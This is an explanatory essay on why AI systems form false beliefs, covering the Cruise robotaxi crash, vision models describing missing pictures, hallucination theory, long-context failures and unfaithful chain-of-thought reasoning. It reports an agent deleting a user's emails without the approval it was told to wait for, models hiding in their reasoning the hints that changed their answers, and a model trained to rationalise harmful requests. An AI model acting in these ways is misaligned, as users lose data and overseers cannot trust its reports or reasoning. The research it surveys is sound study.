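On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later released a report it had commissioned, which included an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The safety engineer Philip Koopman used that report to build a detailed timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

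The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but its planning software considered only whether either would get in the taxi's way. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her.

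The software then had to use tracking data from just before the impact to work out where on the taxi it had occurred. She was lying so close to the front of the taxi that its lidar could pick up only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly concluded that she was beside the taxi and had been hit by its side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the taxi was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't detect that it was there, and the taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

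The woman's legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them, and it never formed the belief that someone was underneath. The taxi stopped only because its wheel sensors showed the left rear wheel turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

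The taxi's error about the woman's location affected what it did after the impact, but its failure to classify her as a pedestrian didn't, because its collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. A test that only counted how often the taxi labelled objects correctly would have missed the location error.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have been early enough to avoid hitting her. It still concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman replies that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people, and that this one had evidence of danger well before she landed. His case is stronger, because Exponent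 also lists the taxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The recall didn't cover the software that had failed to foresee the first collision. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles before the accident, so the fault was unlikely to have shown up earlier.

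### Describing pictures that aren't there

The taxi formed a false belief from poor sensor data, but vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, can form one without any sensor data. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about pictures in 20 categories, without giving them the pictures. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. With added instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, and the rates may be different for newer ones.

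The invented details were also biased towards disease. The team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that it hadn't received, such as chest X-rays and photographs of skin. It diagnosed disease far more often than it found nothing wrong or declined to answer, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a model that behaved like this could report a cancer without mentioning that the photograph was missing.

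High scores on visual tests are hard to interpret because models can often answer the questions without the pictures. Across six widely used tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores when they had no pictures. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. The model learned patterns in how people write such questions, which let it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions it hadn't seen before.

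### Simple judgements that models get wrong

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions on tasks such as counting objects, tracing lines and reading text. Three people all answered each question correctly. The researchers excluded questions that a model could answer from the text alone, as well as those that were easy for current models. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, scoring 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting.

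These scores are generous because a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right, whereas an agent that deletes a folder after misreading the screen gets only one attempt. But removing the easy questions lowered the scores, so they don't show how often models misread ordinary pictures. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports that on existing benchmarks Astra scored 82.7 on counting, where people scored 94.0, and 77.0 on recognising what a picture shows, where people scored 98.9. Astra matched people at reading text, with 98.1 to their 98.0. The photographer's assistant is therefore more likely to be right if it reads the number of files in a folder than if it counts the thumbnails.

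Counting accuracy also depends heavily on the number of objects. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots models could count correctly about 80% of the time. The limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which tended to report too few beyond that. In *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026), versions of GPT-5 and Claude were nearly perfect at counting the crossings in a drawing of a knot when there were 8, but did no better than chance when there were 20. A developer who tested only simple drawings would have wrongly concluded that these models could count crossings reliably.

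Some tasks that people find easy are too hard for almost every model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people solved nearly all of them, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. GPT-5.5 solved 2 without the pictures, so seeing them helped it very little.

Models can improve quickly on a particular weakness. The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 13.3%, on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. The best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* scored 50.1%, though people score about 90%.

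A model can perceive a picture correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) asked models to write out what a diagram contained before answering a question about it. In 115 of the main model's 144 errors, the written description was exactly right. More accurate perception wouldn't have prevented those errors, because the model already had the information it needed.

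### What perception has in its favour

A system can often look again. Suppose the detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity raises an alarm, which has a 9% chance of being right, and then another in the next frame. If errors in different frames are independent, the second alarm raises the chance that someone is in the road to about 91%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because a shadow that looks like a person in one frame will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later.

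Looking from a different position can help more than looking several times from the same one. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, gives a toy example of a car that wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the other car is fast, because it will already have passed, but causes a collision if it is slow. Engineers have told the first car that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. The first car's colour sensor works at close range but swaps red and blue at a distance. A distant blue car therefore registers as red, and the first car believes it can turn. Looking again from the same square would not correct this belief, but the car moves one square forward before it has to decide, registers the other car as blue, and drives straight on.

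One sensor can also expose another's errors, as the taxi's wheel sensors did when its lidar and cameras had failed. For vision-language models, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the picture. If the answers barely differ, the model isn't basing them on the picture.

Feedback from the world is often quick too. If the photographer's assistant copies the pictures to another disk, it can immediately open some of the copies to check whether they work. If it deletes the originals first, it may find out just as quickly that there was no backup, but by then the pictures are gone.

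## How does memory mislead AI systems?

The photographer's assistant can inspect the backup drive only while it is plugged in. The rest of the time, the assistant depends on three kinds of memory: its weights, its context, and any outside store of notes and documents it can search.

These memories fail in different ways. The weights are least reliable for rare facts and facts that have changed since training, and a model can state a wrong fact as fluently as a right one. In a long context, a model may overlook information or confuse it with something similar. Notes go out of date and lose their caveats, but people can read them and compare them with the drive.

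### Why models invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They assume, generously, that this text contains no errors, and prove that a model which imitates it well will still make some. The proof compares generating statements with judging them. It uses a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text's distribution, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. We can use the model as a judge by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability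 above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible falsehoods.

Let *c* be the share of the test that this judge gets wrong, *g* the share of the model's own statements that are false, and *V* the number of possible true statements. Then

*g* ≥ 2*c* − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model is calibrated. It is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the text it imitates.

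The bound follows from counting the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *f* of the falsehoods. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/*E*, so the model generates one of them at least a fraction *f* of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects true statements that make up a fraction *r* of the text. A calibrated model generates statements below the threshold about a fraction *r* of the time. True statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of that, because each has a probability of 1/*E* or less, so the rest must be false. Adding the two amounts of falsehood gives the bound *f* + *r* − *V*/*E* − *δ*, and *f* + *r* is 2*c* because each half of the test contributes half the score.

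Suppose a model has never seen the photographer's birthday and has to give a date. One of the 365 dates is right and the other 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so when judging whether each date is correct, it rejects them all. It is wrong about the true date and right about the false ones, so *c* is one half. With *δ* at zero, the bound implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is consistent with a model that picks a date at random being wrong 364 times in 365.

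A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but its output would look nothing like the training text, so *δ* would be large. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. If the model gives the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities improves its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it hasn't seen using a method of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. The model may remember the birthdays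 it saw once, but their share is an estimate of the share it never saw.

The exact floor is a little lower. If *s* is the share of facts seen once and *N* the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples, an *s* of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a *δ* of zero, this comes to 18%.

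Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering two or three. It receives the word as fragments, roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, which obscures its spelling. A related model that spelled the word out in its chain of thought counted correctly. Models also repeat some of the falsehoods in real training text.

### Why they keep guessing

After pretraining, developers refine the model in post-training, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of the tests developers compete on. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench,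 gave some, but its marking scheme may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose that tests should state a confidence target *t*, award one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. This is the same action threshold as before, with *B* equal to 1 and *C* equal to the penalty. For the photographer's 99% threshold, a test would deduct 99 points for a wrong answer.

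OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The paper gives the example of a program that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to someone whose question wasn't in the database.

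In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the emphasis on incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores associations between words and has no representation of the world. It must always produce a next fragment of text, so where its training data is sparse, it fills the gap with something coherent. They think better scoring could change how often a model appears to guess but couldn't enable it to detect that it lacks a fact. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a store of established facts and blocks the ones that fail.

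This argument proves less than Ackermann and Emanuilov claim. "I don't know" is a sequence of fragments too, so a model that must always write something can still abstain, and they concede that it could learn to do so as a pattern. Whether it can learn when to abstain depends on whether its activations carry information about its own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 finding that they do. Ackermann and Emanuilov's checker is useful where somebody has compiled the facts, but its success doesn't show that training must fail.

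A more serious difficulty is that a model may have too little information about which of its answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, think models have improved mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as some published methods do. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, so it gives only 36 correct answers instead of 75. Developers who want a useful product may not accept that loss, even if every test rewards abstention.

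Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests is also weaker than their theorem about pretraining. It shows that guessing is the best policy under the usual scoring, but doesn't measure how much of the guessing the scoring causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them empirically.

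In an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a "fact" is a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. Even the photographer's true birthday would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

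### Facts that have changed

A model can also accurately remember a fact that is no longer true. Suppose "Sync" in the photographer's backup program used to only copy new files to the drive, but an update released after the model's training made it also delete extra files on the drive. The model will still recommend "Sync" confidently because it learned from thousands of old help pages, and nothing in its weights will reflect the update.

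Knowing when a model's training data ends doesn't fully show how current its knowledge is. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that a model's effective cut-off for a subject can be much earlier than the one its developer reports. Recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material, and the software that removes duplicates misses many near-copies of old versions. If 10,000 pages describe the old behaviour of "Sync" and 50 describe the new, a model may learn the old behaviour even though the update came before its cut-off.

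### Losing things in a long context

Putting the current manual in the context avoids the problem, provided the model uses it. A transformer scores each earlier fragment of text and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, which determine how much each fragment influences the next one. If, in one such calculation, the fragment that matters scores 8 and *n* others score 0, its share is *e*⁸/(*e*⁸ + *n*). That is 75% with 1,000 other fragments, but 3% with 100,000. This example exaggerates the loss, because real models run many of these calculations at once and learn to sharpen them, but it shows why extra text can do harm even when none of it is false.

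Where information appears in a model's context also affects how well the model uses it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 20 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly about 76% of the time when that passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it came tenth. It scored 56% with no passages, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle.

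That model is long obsolete, and later ones became very good at finding a sentence that shares words with the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) therefore removed the shared words. For instance, a model had to say which character had been to Dresden when the text mentioned only that Yuki lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell to less than half their short-text scores. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on a task as simple as copying a string of repeated words.

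Newer models are much better at this, though not perfect. In one test, a conversation of up to a million tokens contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must recall the response to a particular one. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, against 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. An agent faces much the same task when it has listed six similar folders during a long session and must recall which one the photographer told it to keep.

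### Finding the wrong note, or an old one

To search an outside store, the software usually splits the documents into passages and turns each into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It turns the query into a list too, finds the passages with the closest lists and pastes them into the context. Similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether a passage answers the question. "The nightly backup completed" and "the nightly backup did not complete" can have very similar lists. A log from the photographer's old laptop may match better than one from her new laptop because it is longer and mentions backups more often.

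Kalai and colleagues note that the ability to search doesn't stop a model from guessing when the search fails, because the usual tests still reward a guess. Yona and colleagues add that an agent has to judge when a search is needed, and how far to trust a result that conflicts with the information stored in its weights. A model with a poor sense of its own uncertainty will judge both badly.

The right note may also be too old. Suppose a backup program has a 2% chance of silently stopping in any month, and nobody restarts it. If an assistant correctly noted in March that backups were running, the note has a 98% chance of still being true in April, which is already below the photographer's threshold of 99%. By September the chance is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. The note's wording stays the same, so the assistant can allow for this only if the note has a date and the assistant considers how quickly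 that kind of fact changes.

### How "probably" disappears

When a context fills up, the software around an agent often has the model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. Suppose the assistant has written:

"The wedding folder is probably safe to delete. The backup report lists it, but I haven't opened the copy."

The first summary shortens this to "Wedding folder: in backup report, probably safe to delete." This is accurate, but it omits the reason for the doubt and the obvious way to resolve it. Hours later, a second summary, covering forty folders, lists this one under "Safe to delete". The assistant reads the list, finds no doubt recorded and deletes the folder.

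If "probably" meant 90%, deleting had an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99, or −9, and neither summary improved that value. A summariser with a 10% chance of dropping a given qualification in each round has about a 65% chance of losing it within ten rounds.

Models seem to drop qualifications more than people do. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined thousands of summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise more broadly than the research did, for example by turning "was effective in these patients" into "is effective". Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more.

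In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent lost an instruction. She had told it to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger a summary, and by her account the summary left out the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

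Human memory has a related weakness. In experiments published in 1932 by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, people passed a story along a chain, each retelling the previous person's written version, and unfamiliar details dropped out or turned into familiar ones. In both cases, each version is rebuilt from the one before, without access to the original. An agent has an advantage over Bartlett's subjects because its software can easily keep the full log and let it reread the original entry before it deletes anything.

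Rereading doesn't help if the original entry was false. Suppose the assistant starts a copy, sees no error message and writes "backup complete", although the drive was full and the copy stopped halfway. In the next session it reads this as a record of what happened. It then repeats the claim in a project summary and a list of finished tasks, and a later search returns three notes that agree. All three come from one unchecked assumption, which would be easier to spot if the first note had been "copy command returned no error". (Someone else can plant a false note deliberately, which is a matter of testimony.)

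### Correcting one fact and missing the rest

Retraining a whole model to correct one false or outdated belief is expensive, so researchers have tried to edit single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated one layer of a model as a lookup table. A pattern of activations that stands for the Eiffel Tower goes in, and a pattern that leads the model to write "Paris" comes out. They calculated a small change to the layer's weights that made the same input lead to "Rome", while changing its output for other inputs as little as possible. The edited model also gave the new answer to rephrased questions.

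Editing a fact in a model often leaves the more distant consequences of that fact unchanged. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edits with questions that require more than one step. For example, after an edit that changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, a model should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is. The editing methods they tried did well on the edited facts but failed badly on the multi-step questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found similar failures across about 5,000 edits, and got better results by stating the new fact in the context. Slocum and colleagues' models with edited weights had the same weakness.

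This is probably because a model doesn't derive all its beliefs from a small set of facts. Its training text stated many times who the prime minister's spouse was, so the weights may store that as a separate association, which doesn't change when someone edits the prime minister's name. A model can even store a fact separately from its reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

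Saved notes have this problem too, and the consequences can be more immediate. Suppose the photographer's assistant has two notes: "backups are on the blue drive" and "the red drive is spare and can be wiped". She moves the backups to the red drive and says so, and the assistant corrects the first note. The second note is now false too, but it doesn't mention backups, so a search for notes about backups may not find it. The assistant could then wipe the backups the next time it needs an empty disk. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that recorded the reasons for each of its beliefs and withdrew any belief whose reasons no longer held. If the second note had recorded that the red drive was spare because the backups were on the blue one, the assistant could have found and removed it when the backups moved.

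## How does reasoning lead AI systems to false beliefs?

The photographer's assistant can use inference to form beliefs about things it has neither seen nor stored. For example, it reads in a log that the backup program ran last night, finds in the settings that the program copies the Pictures folder, and knows that the wedding photographs are in that folder. It infers that the photographs have been backed up. Each step in an inference like this adds another chance of error.

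### How errors accumulate

If each step in a chain of 100 is right 99% of the time and nobody checks the steps, the whole chain is right 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. A checker that finds and corrects nine in ten errors cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the chain's reliability to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The chain would reach the photographer's 99% threshold only if each step were right about 99.99% of the time.

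If each step in a chain of reasoning is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *H* steps are right is *pᴴ*, which falls to a given level *s* when *H* = ln *s*/ln *p*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter. The chance falls to one half after 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

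These figures assume that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result, and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the same arithmetic to each fragment of text to argue that language models are more likely to go wrong as their texts get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this arithmetic is accurate only if errors are independent, and that they aren't in a model that rereads its own output as it writes.

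The formula for independent errors doesn't work when errors share a cause. Suppose the assistant compares 100 folders with a backup drive, and its only mistake is that in 1% of jobs it picks the wrong drive and gets all 100 comparisons wrong. Each comparison is still right 99% of the time, but the whole job is now right 99% of the time too, far more often than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It concludes that long tasks tend to end either well or disastrously, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

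One error can also cause the next. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. The team then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Models were more likely to get the hundredth turn wrong when the record contained more wrong totals, and larger models had the same problem. This may be because models learn to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible way to continue a text full of them.

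The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reasoned in writing at each turn. GPT-5, released in 2025, could do 2,176 additions in one go and get the right total at least 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But the task is artificially easy because the model has the plan and all the facts it needs.

### Bad steps, false premises and convenient conclusions

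Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, contained steps that didn't follow from what came before. The models occasionally made a nonsensical simplification or leap and still wrote down the correct solution, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who marked only the final answers would have missed the bad reasoning, which might give a wrong answer to the next problem.

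As Goldman recognised, valid steps can also produce false beliefs when a premise is false. In the running-total task, a model that makes one error on turn 10 can add perfectly for the next 90 turns and still write a false total on every turn. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this failure in agents that do longer jobs. An agent may leave out a filter or use the wrong column of a table, then reuse the result in later steps as if it were correct. The final report is consistent but wrong, and checking the logic of each later step wouldn't reveal the problem.

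Biased reasoning favours a conclusion that permits what the system is already doing. The psychologist Ziva Kunda described this in people in 1990 and called it "motivated reasoning". Howe and Carroll (2025) summarise it in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* as reasoning towards a desired outcome by emphasising the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues found a language model fitting its reasoning to an answer it had been given. They gave it a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation with several steps, one of which gave 0.8, and arrived at 4. But when the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint to 0.8, the value it needed to reach 4.

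Biased reasoning can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose the assistant finds ten worthless clues about whether the photographer's pictures are backed up, each equally likely to suggest that there is a copy or that there isn't. About 95% of the time, at least three of the ten will suggest a copy. If the assistant writes down only those three, the photographer will read what looks like a reasonable argument for deleting her pictures.

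### How training could produce biased reasoning

Training can teach a model to reason towards a rewarded conclusion, even if the model doesn't want anything as a person does. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer or action, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, whether or not that reasoning was sound. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space could learn to write reasoning that leads to deleting files.

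Howe and Carroll deliberately created such a conflict. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to recommend one kind of choice, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that favoured the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly misread them to justify what its training had rewarded. In another version, the researchers rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In one chain of thought, the model defended writing a racist essay by claiming it would make people angry and so help combat racism.

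A second model scored how biased the reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers scored 50 of the same examples and was within a point of it on 46. The experiment does have a weakness, which is that the main instructions asked the model to say which answer it thought was correct before it worked through the principles, and this invites rationalisation. The trend usually appeared without that request too, though less smoothly. So training can produce biased reasoning, but a small model with fewer than 240 training examples per task can't tell us how common it is in commercial systems. (A later section describes incidents from 2026 in which such reasoning preceded harmful acts.)

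### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

People could catch many of these failures by reading a model's chain of thought if it faithfully described how the model reached its answer. Sometimes it doesn't, even in trivial cases. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

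In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation of its answer could leave out the main cause of that answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models' explanations defended these answers and did not mention the pattern.

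Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked, whereas developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding hints to exam questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the length of an explanation was not evidence that it was candid.

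Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had given it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen key 79.4% of the time but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

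These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score. He suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader, and the model may have changed. When he judged all the cases by a different procedure, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. He also searched for words associated with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

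Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving something out of a chain of thought doesn't make the rest of it false. Any explanation in words has to compress the computation, and a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even if none of them mentions it. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting models write more also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good objection to dismissing chains of thought as decoration, but it is less reassuring for the photographer. If her assistant's belief about the backup comes from an old note, but its reasoning mentions only the program's settings, she won't know to check the note.

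In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They fitted probes to the activations of three small models just before the models began to reason. The probes predicted whether a hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could after reading the complete chain of thought. This suggests that the hint had often determined the answer before the reasoning began, although a probe might instead detect that the model is unsure about the question and therefore easy to sway. Hints changed answers least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue for several answers.

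Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. The model's confidence in its eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through for Google's Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. Before the jump, the models often tried out other answers and dropped them. Afterwards, they often expressed doubt and rechecked their work, but they hardly ever changed their answer.

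To test this further, the team altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Altering numbers before the jump changed the answer in 39% of runs, compared with 5% for numbers after it, so the early reasoning helped determine the answer. But the team kept only the chains in which reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence, and dropped the questions it could answer correctly without reasoning, so the results don't show how often models reason needlessly.

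### When a second look helps

Asking a model to check its own answer can make things worse. Let *a* be the chance that the first answer is right, *r* the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and *k* the chance that it spoils a right one. After the review, the answer is right with a probability of

*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which is an improvement only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ak*. If a review spoils 5% of right answers, a model that starts at 60% gains as long as it fixes more than 7.5% of its wrong answers. A model that starts at 90% has to fix more than 45% of them. The checker that corrected nine errors in ten has the same vulnerability. If it also spoiled one right step in 100, the chain of 100 steps would be right only 33% of the time, which is worse than with no checker at all.

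Early language models were poor at correcting their own answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts tests on models from 2023. Reviewing an answer without new information often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse, while reliable outside feedback helped. Later results are more mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes models that recovered from errors researchers had inserted into their reasoning. But in the small models examined in *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), accuracy fell once self-correction passed a certain length.

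A model may find it easier to notice an inserted error than one of its own. It might never have made the inserted one, whereas the weights that produced its own mistake also produce the review. A second look is most likely to catch a slip, such as a wrong addition or an overlooked condition, because the model could easily get it right on another attempt. It is least likely to catch a false belief in the weights. If the assistant learned from old help pages that "Sync" only copies files, it will probably believe this again when it reviews its plan, and the review will add a confident paragraph in defence of pressing the button. (Comparing many separate answers by majority vote is a different method, which a later section covers.)

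### Running code and proving theorems

An outside check adds information that the original reasoning didn't contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a second model's critique isn't necessarily an outside check, since that model may be drawing inferences from much the same record. Running the program is one, because the program can crash however persuasively the model argued that it would work. But a failed test may reveal a symptom without its cause, and a faulty test can lead the model to make the wrong repair. Tests also cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, so a renaming script could pass 50 tests and still fail on a folder with an accent in its name.

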